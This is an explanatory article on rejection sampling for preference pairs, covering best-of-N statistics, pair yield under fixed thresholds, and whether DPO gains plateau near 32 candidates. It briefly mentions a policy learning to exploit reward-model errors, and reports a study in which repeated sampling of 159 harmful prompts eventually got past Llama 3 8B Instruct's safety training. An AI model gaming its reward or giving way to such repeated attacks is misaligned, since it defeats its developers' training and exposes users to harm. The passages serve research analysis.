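# Rejection sampling for preference pairs: how results change with the number of candidates per prompt, and where gains stop

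## How preference pairs are made by sampling and scoring

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers to instructions. Many developers then add preference training, which uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers adjust the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

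People can write and rank preference pairs by hand, but this is slow and expensive. A common alternative is to sample several responses from the model itself, score them with another program, and keep a good one and a bad one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes sampling four responses per prompt, grading them with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The developers used supervised fine-tuning and then trained on the pairs, without reinforcement learning.

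This recipe requires choosing N, the number of responses per prompt. A larger N takes more compute and changes which responses end up in the pairs, but it does not always produce a better model.

### One prompt, five candidates

Suppose a prompt asks for a street party invitation that has at most 60 words, includes the word "Saturday", contains no commas, and ends with a question mark. A developer runs the policy, which is the language model that generates the responses and usually also the model being trained, on this prompt N = 5 times. Each output is a candidate. The policy picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the five candidates differ, and a higher temperature makes them differ more.

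Next, a scorer grades the candidates. Here are invented grades from two scorers: a reward model and a program that counts how many of the four conditions each invitation meets.

| Candidate | Reward model's score | Conditions met (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 4 |
| B | −0.3 | 2 |
| C | 2.1 | 3 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 0.9 | 3 |

Using the reward model's scores, the developer takes C as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, and discards A, D and E. The margin is the difference in score, 2.4. Using the count of conditions instead would give the pair A and D, so the same five texts can yield two pairs that share no responses. The developer repeats this process over thousands of prompts and trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

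Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used this procedure with real models in *SimPO*. They drew five responses per prompt at temperature 0.8, scored them with the reward model PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs raised its score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (described below) from 26.0% to 40.3%. Using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, improved the results significantly further.

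### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually train it on human comparisons, through a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ short for the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the margin of 2.4 between C and B gives 0.92. Developers train the reward model by adjusting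 it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The result is a rough estimate of human opinion. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two responses directly. It matched the recorded human preference in 73% of held-out comparisons between summaries and 70% of those between assistant replies. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, grading responses according to written instructions, as gpt-oss-120b did for LLM-jp-4. Its grades are also estimates.

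A verifier is an ordinary program that checks stated conditions. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, wrote 23 kinds of condition that code can test and generated 48,000 prompts, each combining four, five or six of them. One prompt asks for a study guide on the American Revolution with the eighth sentence in capitals, exactly seven parentheses, a prescribed opening sentence and a one-line summary at the end. The score is the fraction of conditions that the response meets:

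$$R(y \mid x, C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} V(y \mid x, c)$$

$C$ is the set of conditions in the prompt, $|C|$ is their number, and $V$ equals 1 if response $y$ meets condition $c$ and 0 otherwise. With four conditions, only five scores are possible, so ties are common, whereas exact ties are rare with a reward model. A verifier also does not grade anything outside its conditions, so a dull study guide that meets them, for example by containing seven parentheses, scores as high as a good one.

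### Why the policy writes its own training data

Data is on-policy when the current version of the model being trained generated it. Strictly, that means sampling new responses throughout training, as reinforcement learning methods do. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with offline training, which uses a fixed dataset regardless of who or what wrote the responses. Sampling all the candidates once from the starting model, as in the street-party example, falls between the two. Meng and colleagues describe their version as "closer to" on-policy, which seems right because the pairs match the model's outputs well at the first training step and less well as the model changes.

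Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling generally helps when the starting model seldom produces the highest-reward responses. When the starting model already gives those responses high probability, offline supervised training can do well without on-policy sampling.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *RS-DPO*. They trained one copy of a Llama-2-7B model on existing annotated pairs and another on an equal number of pairs made from the best and worst of 16 of the model's own responses. The model's own pairs gave better results, even when the reward model that ranked them was trained on the same annotations. Khaki and colleagues attribute this to the source of the responses, which may well be part of the explanation. But the best and worst of 16 are also likely to differ more than an ordinary annotated pair, and the experiment does not separate the two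 effects.

### From a pair to a change in the model

The usual training method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, from the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It begins from a goal that it shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

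$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the policy's responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' distributions differ, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is included because reward models make mistakes, which the policy could otherwise learn to exploit.

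This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

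The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, and the policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

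Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\theta$ is the set of weights that training adjusts. The logarithm $h(y)$ is positive if the policy gives response $y$ more probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives less. Training lowers the loss by raising $h(y_w)$ above $h(y_l)$.

Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero for C and B, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of C by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, the difference between the two logarithms becomes 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Khaki and colleagues used, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

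In the same example, the gap has to reach 2.4 divided by $\beta$ for the policy to reproduce the reward model's 0.92 probability that C beats B. The required gap is 24 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 4.8 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a smaller $\beta$ allows larger departures from the reference. Liu and colleagues point out that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response as $\beta$ approaches zero, and coincides with the reference as $\beta$ grows without limit.

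The reward model's scores determine which text becomes $y_w$ and which becomes $y_l$, but they don't appear in the DPO loss. A pair with a score margin of 2.4 therefore enters the formula in the same way as a pair with a margin of 0.2. Changing N can affect DPO only by changing which pairs are in the dataset, and that depends on the rule for picking them.

### Rules for picking the pair

Max-min selection, the conventional rule, takes the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It gave the pair C and B above.

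Best against random keeps the highest-scoring response as the chosen one but draws the rejected response at random from the rest. In the example, C might be paired with A, which is nearly as good. Khaki and colleagues found that training with this rule lowered their model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades multi-turn answers, while training with max-min raised it. They attribute the drop to random draws that sometimes mark a good response as rejected, which makes the training signal noisy.

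Kim and colleagues instead use fixed score thresholds, deciding in advance that the chosen response must meet exactly $c$ conditions and the rejected response exactly $r$. With $c = 4$ and $r = 1$, the street-party prompt gives the pair A and D. With $c = 4$ and $r = 0$, it gives no pair, because every candidate met at least one condition. The share of prompts that supply at least one usable pair, called the yield, can matter a great deal under fixed thresholds but hardly matters under max-min selection, where a prompt drops out only if all its candidates tie.

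A threshold can also apply to the margin. Khaki and colleagues test every pair of a prompt's candidates and keep those for which $\sigma(\text{margin}/\tau)$ exceeds a cut-off $\eta$, where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Five candidates make ten pairs. With $\tau = 1$ and the invented reward scores, a cut-off of 0.85 keeps only C over B, and a cut-off of 0.80 also keeps A over B and C over D. One prompt can contribute several pairs, and 16 candidates give 120 pairs to test.

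### What "rejection sampling" refers to

Kim and colleagues use "rejection sampling" to mean the whole procedure of drawing N independent candidates, scoring them and keeping the pair that a rule selects. The term has that meaning from here on, although papers do not all use it the same way.

In statistics, rejection sampling has a stricter meaning. One draws from a convenient distribution and accepts each draw with a probability calculated so that the accepted draws follow a different, target distribution. Picking the top-scoring candidate involves no such calculation, but Liu and colleagues do use the statistical method to build preference pairs.

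Rejection sampling can also mean fine-tuning on the best response alone, with no rejected response. *Llama 2* (2023) uses the term for a step in which Meta's developers sampled several answers per prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does the same, typically with 10 to 30 samples. Lambert defines the term similarly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but notes that there is no canonical implementation. Results for this method do not automatically apply to preference pairs, where a larger N can also change the rejected response. Best-of-N means the highest-scoring of N candidates, which developers can also show to a user without changing the model.

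### Two benchmarks and an open question

AlpacaEval 2 is one of two tests that recur in the experiments on the number of candidates per prompt, N. For each of its 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The win rate is the average probability that this judge assigns to the model's answer being better. Because such judges tend to reward length, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that separates the effect of length from those of the model and the prompt. Setting the length difference to zero in this regression gives the length-controlled win rate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its own win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

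IFEval needs no judge because a program can check whether a response follows each instruction. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It reports both the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts with every instruction followed. The strict score checks the response as written, while the loose score ignores minor extras such as stray formatting marks or an introductory first line.

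The five-candidate recipe passes the first of these tests, but more candidates might work better. *Llama 2* shows that the highest reward among N samples keeps rising up to N = 100, while the median stays flat. However, a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better response, and with more candidates, max-min selection also tends to choose a rejected response with a lower reward. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the recipe of Meng and colleagues and raises N from 5 into the hundreds to test how the extra candidates affect results.

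## What extra candidates add, by the statistics of sampling

Real scorers make mistakes, but the effect of the number of candidates (N) is easier to see with a perfect scorer, which always gives the better response a higher score. The value of extra candidates is then a question of probability, and it depends on whether the selection rule takes the highest-scoring candidate regardless of its score or requires a candidate to reach a fixed score.

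### How high the best score climbs

Suppose the scores of the policy's responses to a single prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues plotted the rewards of 400 responses to each of two randomly picked prompts, under two reward models, and treated them as approximately normal. Two prompts are a small sample, and they also note that rewards are often skewed or clustered, so the figures below are only approximate.

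The expected highest score among N independent candidates is $\mu + m_N\sigma$, where

$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. A candidate with value $z$ is the best if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability $\Phi(z)^{N-1}$. The factor N is there because any of the N candidates can be the best. The integral has no simple general formula, but a computer can evaluate it easily, and the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the result for every N up to 200. The last column of the table gives a common approximation, discussed below.

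| N | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

Each additional candidate raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The fifth adds 0.13 standard deviations and the thirty-third adds 0.013. The gain from each doubling shrinks much more slowly. Going from 8 to 16 candidates adds 0.34 standard deviations, from 16 to 32 adds 0.30, and from 32 to 64 adds 0.27. The last of these doublings adds nearly as much as the one before it, but requires 32 more candidates per prompt instead of 16.

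Because the bell curve is symmetric, the expected lowest score lies as far below the mean as the expected highest score lies above it. The expected margin under max-min selection is therefore $2m_N$ standard deviations, which is 2.3 at N = 5, 4.1 at N = 32 and 5.5 at N = 200. Half of the increase comes from the rejected response scoring lower.

Papers often replace $m_N$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, as Xiao and colleagues do when they estimate how the max-min margin grows. Nobel's lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023) present this expression as an upper bound that holds even when the draws are not independent. It is a poor estimate at the values of N that matter here. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) found that even at a billion draws it gives 6.44, when the true value is 6.09, and urged people to stop using it unless the sample is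 "fantastically large". They replace it with $\Phi^{-1}(1 - e^{-\gamma}/N)$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant, which gives 2.11 at N = 32. The square-root formula also understates how much the max-min margin grows between N = 5 and N = 200, giving a factor of 1.8 when the exact values give 2.4.

This growth has no limit when scores are normal. According to Nobel's notes, the maximum of independent draws converges to the upper end of their distribution as the number of draws increases, and a normal distribution has no upper end. But if the score is the fraction of conditions that a response meets, it cannot exceed 1, so once one candidate meets every condition, further candidates cannot raise the best score.

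### Which responses best-of-N favours

Another way to measure the benefit is to ask how often the best of N candidates beats one fresh response from the same policy. Put the fresh response together with the N candidates. All N + 1 came from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the fresh one comes out on top with probability $1/(N+1)$. The best of N therefore wins with probability

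$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The best of N candidates beats a single new sample with probability N/(N + 1), for any score distribution without ties. This win rate is 80% at N = 4, 97% at N = 32 and 99.5% at N = 200. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound if ties count as half a win. The win rate flattens early because it doesn't measure the size of a win. Between N = 32 and N = 200 it can rise by only 2.5 percentage points, while the expected best score rises by 0.68 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

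The same reasoning gives the full distribution of the chosen response. For a given prompt, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than response $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N scores no higher than $y$ only if all N candidates do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. It scores strictly lower than $y$ with probability $F^-(y)^N$. If no two different responses share a score, the difference is the probability that the best candidate is $y$ itself:

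$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) apply this formula to preference pairs and add the corresponding formula for the lowest scorer, $(1-F^-(y))^N - (1-F(y))^N$.

Suppose the policy's best possible response to a prompt has a probability of 1%. Then $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.99$, and best-of-N returns this response with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, which is about 4% at N = 4, 28% at N = 32 and 87% at N = 200. An equally likely response in the middle of the ranking, with $F = 0.505$ and $F^- = 0.495$, has less than one chance in a billion of being the best of 32. Selection can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the policy, so a response that the policy never produces stays at zero probability. Only responses near the top of the ranking come close to the N-fold increase.

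How far does this move the chosen responses from the policy's ordinary output? When no single response has much probability, one can replace each response by its percentile $u = F(y)$. Fresh responses then lie evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$. That density is also the ratio of the two probabilities, so the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the policy is

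$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The second step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. The divergence is 0.64 at N = 4, 2.50 at N = 32 and 4.30 at N = 200, and it has no upper limit either. As N grows, the chosen responses therefore become better but less typical of the model.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence for language models, is only an upper bound and can be far too high when the policy produces few distinct responses. In their simplest example, the policy gives a good answer or a bad one with equal probability, so best-of-N returns the good answer with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. For any N, the divergence stays at or below $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the fresh responses are equally good. For the prompt "What is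 the capital of France?", they found the formula too high for a Gemma 9B model at N of about 20. The formula works well for long, open-ended answers, where the policy rarely generates the same text twice.

### Yield when a candidate must pass a mark

Under a rule with fixed thresholds, by contrast, more candidates make a prompt likelier to yield a pair but don't make the chosen response any better. This holds if the developer picks at random among the candidates that qualify, because the chosen response is then a random one among the policy's responses that pass, however many are drawn. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method with the same property, which they call rewind-and-repeat. It draws responses until one reaches a set score. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses reach that score, the accepted response has divergence $\ln(1/p)$ from the policy, which doesn't depend on N.

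To calculate the yield, suppose that a candidate qualifies as chosen with probability $p$ and as rejected with probability $q$, and that no candidate can qualify as both. A prompt fails to supply a pair if no candidate qualifies as chosen, which has probability $(1-p)^N$, or if none qualifies as rejected, which has probability $(1-q)^N$. Adding these counts twice the cases where both happen, so one overlap has to come off, and that overlap has probability $(1-p-q)^N$. The yield is

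$$Y = 1 - (1-p)^N - (1-q)^N + (1-p-q)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.2$, yield is about 9% at N = 4, 27% at 8, 54% at 16, 81% at 32 and 96% at 64. At N = 32, the candidates almost always include one bad enough to reject, so nearly all the prompts that yield no pair lack a candidate good enough to choose, which is the rarer kind. From there on, yield is close to $1 - (1-p)^N$. Going from 32 to 64 adds pairs for another 16% of prompts, and further increases can add at most the remaining 4%.

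The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with a verifier. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) draws a group of responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the responses pass or all fail, the comparison gives no signal. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls the chance of a mixed group the prompt's learnability. For $N$ responses, it equals $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$, which is the yield formula with $q = 1 - p$. Learnability peaks at $p = 1/2$, where even a group of four is mixed 87.5% of the time, and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

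The required N becomes very large near those ends. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a prompt with $p = 0.5$ needs three responses on average to produce both a pass and a failure. A prompt with $p = 0.01$ needs 100 on average, and about 229 for a 90% chance of producing both.

### When prompts differ in difficulty

The example above gave every prompt the same $p$. In practice, $p$ varies between prompts, which lowers the yield even if the average stays the same. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 for a fifth of the prompts, 0.025 for two fifths and zero for the remaining two fifths. The average is still 0.05. With $q = 0.2$ for every prompt, the yields compare as follows.

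| N | Every prompt has $p = 0.05$ | Mixed prompts, average $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 8% |
| 8 | 27% | 19% |
| 16 | 54% | 32% |
| 32 | 81% | 42% |
| 64 | 96% | 52% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The mixed set's yield can't exceed 60%, because 40% of its prompts have no response that could qualify as chosen. In general, yield can't exceed the share of prompts for which both $p$ and $q$ are above zero. Very easy prompts can also produce no pairs, if the policy never gives an answer bad enough to reject.

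N also changes which prompts the pairs come from. The easiest fifth of the mixed prompts supplies 77% of the pairs at N = 4 but 38% at N = 64, where the harder prompts, with $p = 0.025$, supply the rest. A model trained on the N = 64 dataset therefore sees a harder mix of prompts as well as more pairs.

For the chosen response in a pair, researchers have measured coverage in detail, usually on mathematics. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The average failure rate over a benchmark shrinks far more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed both patterns with the Pythia family of models on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark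 of competition mathematics, and traced the slow average to a small share of problems with tiny success rates. If the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$, then the average failure rate falls in proportion to $N^{-b}$, and under mild conditions the converse also holds.

An exception in their data fits this explanation. When attackers repeatedly tried 159 harmful prompts to get past models' safety training, the attackers' average failure rate followed a power law for most models but fell faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every prompt eventually worked on that model, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline.

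*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law by changing variables from $p$ to $pN$. This change also indicates that, once N is large, the remaining failures come mostly from problems whose success rate is around $1/N$ or lower. At N = 32, these are problems the model solves about 3% of the time or less.

When success rates vary between problems, the average rate can lead to a large overestimate of how many problems repeated sampling will solve. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that succeeds on about 27% of single attempts. If every problem had that success rate, 16 attempts at each would solve more than 99% of them, but 256 attempts solved only 88%.

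Bay and Yearick also found a correlation of about 0.40 between attempts at the same problem, which measures how strongly success depends on the problem. They show that if success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems left unsolved follows a power law in the number of attempts. With an average success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.40, the exponent is about 0.4, so halving the number of unsolved problems takes nearly six times as many attempts. The predicted coverage at 256 attempts is 90%, close to the measured 88%. Higher coverage helps only if the developer can recognise the correct attempt. When the model's most common answer was chosen instead, accuracy was 45%, a level it had already reached by about 64 attempts.

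It is hard to tell from samples whether coverage has a true ceiling. A prompt with $p = 0.001$ yields no success in 256 attempts 77% of the time, and then looks the same as a prompt with $p = 0$. *Knapsack RL* faced this problem when drawing 256 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics prompts, and left out the prompts whose responses all passed or all failed. Stronger policies don't remove the difficulty, because hard prompts become easy and then lack failures. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) cites a finding that, as models improve, more than half of prompts can give all-correct or all-incorrect groups even at N = 32. If $p$ were between 0.1 and 0.9, this would happen to fewer than 4% of groups, so most of those prompts must have $p$ close to 0 or 1.

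### Slow growth is not a plateau

Researchers usually compare values of N that double or nearly double, and on that scale the expected maximum rises in nearly a straight line. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits it for N from 2 to 300 with $0.66 + 0.40\ln N$, which explains about 99% of the variation and corresponds to an average gain of 0.27 standard deviations per doubling. The curve does not change at N = 32. Measured rewards behave similarly. For 1,000 prompts, Xiao and colleagues found that the average reward of the three highest-scoring responses kept rising as they drew more samples, under both of their reward models.

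At N = 32, the chosen responses in max-min pairs still improve by almost as much per doubling as before. If a model trained on these pairs stops improving there, the slow growth of the maximum cannot fully explain it. Something else must cancel the gain, such as errors in the scores, worsening rejected responses, or a training loss that improves the model little when the chosen response gets better.

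Results can plateau without any such fault, because the supply of new pairs runs out. In the example where every prompt has $p = 0.05$, most of the supply is gone by 32 candidates. In the mixed example, which has the same average pass rate, yield is still rising at 64. A developer therefore can't predict where results should level off from the average pass rate alone, and has to count the usable pairs at each N. If the developer trains on the same number of pairs at every N, a higher yield can affect the model only by changing which prompts those pairs come from. Experiments that used a program as the scorer, where results levelled off near 32, allow a check on this explanation.

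## The plateau near 32 samples when a program checks the answers

Kim and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, found that results levelled off near N = 32. They scored the candidates with a verifier, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the plateau. The supply of new pairs may have run out instead, but this can't be checked without the number of pairs they trained on at each N, which they do not report.

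### Prompts that a program can grade

Kim and colleagues generated their 48,000 prompts automatically. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct remove the conditions from existing instructions, such as those in IFEval, and then write new requests in the style of the stripped ones. A small text-similarity model helped to filter out near-duplicates. For each remaining request, they drew four, five or six compatible conditions at random from their list of 23, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worked them into the request in ordinary language. There are about 16,000 prompts for each number of conditions.

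In one prompt, the model must write a motivational speech for a high school graduation that meets five conditions. The response must capitalise its vowels, put seven words in bold, begin its sixth sentence with "today", contain exactly three exclamation marks, and end with a "TL;DR" line that sums up the speech in one sentence. A response with four exclamation marks that meets the other four conditions scores 4/5, or 0.8.

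### Training and testing

Kim and colleagues sampled candidates from the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 1.0. They kept every pair that matched their fixed thresholds, so one prompt could supply several pairs, but they used no response in more than one pair. They trained the policy with DPO for a single pass through the pairs, in batches of 32.

The researchers tested each trained model on IFEval, whose prompts contain at most three conditions. They also used three harder sets of about 500 prompts each, which combine four, five or six of IFEval's conditions. IFEval's conditions differ from the 23 in the training prompts, so a higher score means the model learned something more general than the conditions it was trained on. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt at temperature 0.7, and the researchers averaged the results. Their hard score is the share of responses that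 meet every condition.

Before preference training, the policy's hard score was 71.7% on IFEval and 27.8%, 14.2% and 7.3% on the sets with four, five and six conditions. The policy often came close, meeting 68% of the individual conditions on the five-condition set.

### Results from 4 to 64 candidates

The main experiments used 64 candidates per prompt. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues made new pairs with N = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, using only five-condition prompts. The chosen response met four conditions, while the rejected response met one in the first series and two in the second. They trained models on these pairs and tested the models on all four sets.

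Scores rose steadily until N = 32, where performance "begins to saturate or even deteriorate". The paper plots the scores but gives no table and reports no repeated training runs, so a small drop at N = 64 could be chance. The only evidence for the plateau is the comparison between 32 and 64, because the paper tests nothing larger. A slow rise could look flat over one doubling and show up only at 128 or 256 candidates.

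### What a larger N could change

At every N, the chosen response met four of the five conditions. A larger N also produces more candidates that meet all five, but this selection rule doesn't use them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the best of 64 candidates makes better training data than the best of 32. A larger N could only let more prompts supply a pair, add harder prompts, or add more pairs from the same prompts.

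The first of these effects is the yield, and a rough calculation suggests where it would level off. Suppose that a candidate meets each condition independently with probability 0.68, the policy's rate on the five-condition test set. About 34% of candidates would then meet exactly four conditions, 15% exactly two, and just under 4% exactly one. The same assumption predicts that 14% would meet all five, which matches the measured hard score. The yield formula for fixed thresholds gives these results:

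| N | Yield, 4 conditions against 1 | Yield, 4 conditions against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 36% |
| 8 | 24% | 71% |
| 16 | 45% | 93% |
| 32 | 70% | Over 99% |
| 64 | 91% | Almost 100% |

On these figures, bad responses are scarcer than good ones. The 4-against-2 series would stop gaining new prompts soon after N = 16, while the 4-against-1 series would still be gaining many at N = 64. Kim and colleagues describe a single plateau around 32 for both series, but the two should have levelled off at different points if yield alone determined the results.

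This is only weak evidence against yield being the whole explanation. The 68% comes from test prompts with different conditions, sampled at a lower temperature, and the calculation treats all prompts as equally difficult. If the training prompts are much harder for the policy, responses that meet four conditions become the scarce ones. Both series depend on those responses, so they could level off together. A count of usable prompts at each N would settle this. But for five-condition prompts, Kim and colleagues plot such counts only for pairs whose chosen response met all five conditions.

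### How many pairs did each model train on?

In their main comparisons, Kim and colleagues kept both the number of pairs and the number of distinct prompts equal. They don't mention doing this for the scaling experiment, and they don't report the number of pairs at each N. The meaning of the plateau depends on whether they kept these numbers equal there too.

If training used every available pair, the dataset at N = 64 was, on average, at least twice as large as the one at N = 32. The 64 candidates can be split into two batches of 32, each of which supplies its own pairs, and the leftovers from both may combine into a few more. So the number of pairs keeps growing even after nearly every prompt has supplied one. In the rough calculation above, the 4-against-1 series would have about 1.2 pairs per prompt at N = 32 and 2.3 at N = 64. With one epoch of training, twice the pairs also means twice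 the training steps. The plateau would then mean that doubling the data no longer helped.

DPO can plateau quite early as pairs are added. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that, in mathematical reasoning, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500, and sometimes better. A random 5,000 might do worse, but adding pairs did help less as the set grew.

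The steady rise in scores that Kim and colleagues observed from N = 4 to N = 32 suggests that the dataset grew with N. If the number of pairs had been the same at every N, it could not have exceeded what four candidates per prompt supply, and at N = 4 almost every pair comes from a different prompt. Extra candidates would then have added little variety and mainly replaced easier prompts with harder ones. The study also found that training on harder prompts tends to lower scores, so scores would probably have risen little between N = 4 and N = 32, or even fallen.

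In the main results, 4-against-1 pairs from five-condition prompts (four conditions met against one) appear in several comparisons, always with 64 candidates per prompt. Training on them gave an IFEval score of 79.0% in the comparison between rejection sampling and tree search, but only 76.6% in a comparison of six kinds of pair. For 4-against-2 pairs, the score fell from 78.1% to 74.6%. The scores for 5-against-2 pairs were identical in both comparisons, to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that 5-against-2 pairs were the scarcest of the six kinds, and that the researchers cut the other datasets to match. If so, training on less data lowered the scores by between two and four points, with the number of candidates and both thresholds unchanged.

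That effect is large compared with the total gain of about seven points from preference training. A growing dataset could therefore well explain the rise up to N = 32, though it's unclear how much of the effect comes from more pairs and how much from more prompts.

### Does the plateau call for search?

Kim and colleagues conclude that rejection sampling has limits that more candidates cannot remove, and that further gains may require a more sophisticated search, such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The scaling experiment doesn't test whether search would help, because it includes no search method. To show that it would, an experiment would have to give MCTS the same increasing budgets and find that its scores kept rising after those for rejection sampling had stopped.

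The main experiments compare the two methods at one budget each. On IFEval, tree search scored 78.6% with 4-against-1 pairs and 78.5% with 4-against-2 pairs, compared with 79.0% and 78.1% for rejection sampling. On the three harder sets, tree search was ahead by 1.5 to 2.2 points with 4-against-2 pairs and roughly level with 4-against-1 pairs. Search may have a modest advantage in some settings, but these results don't show that it overcomes the plateau.

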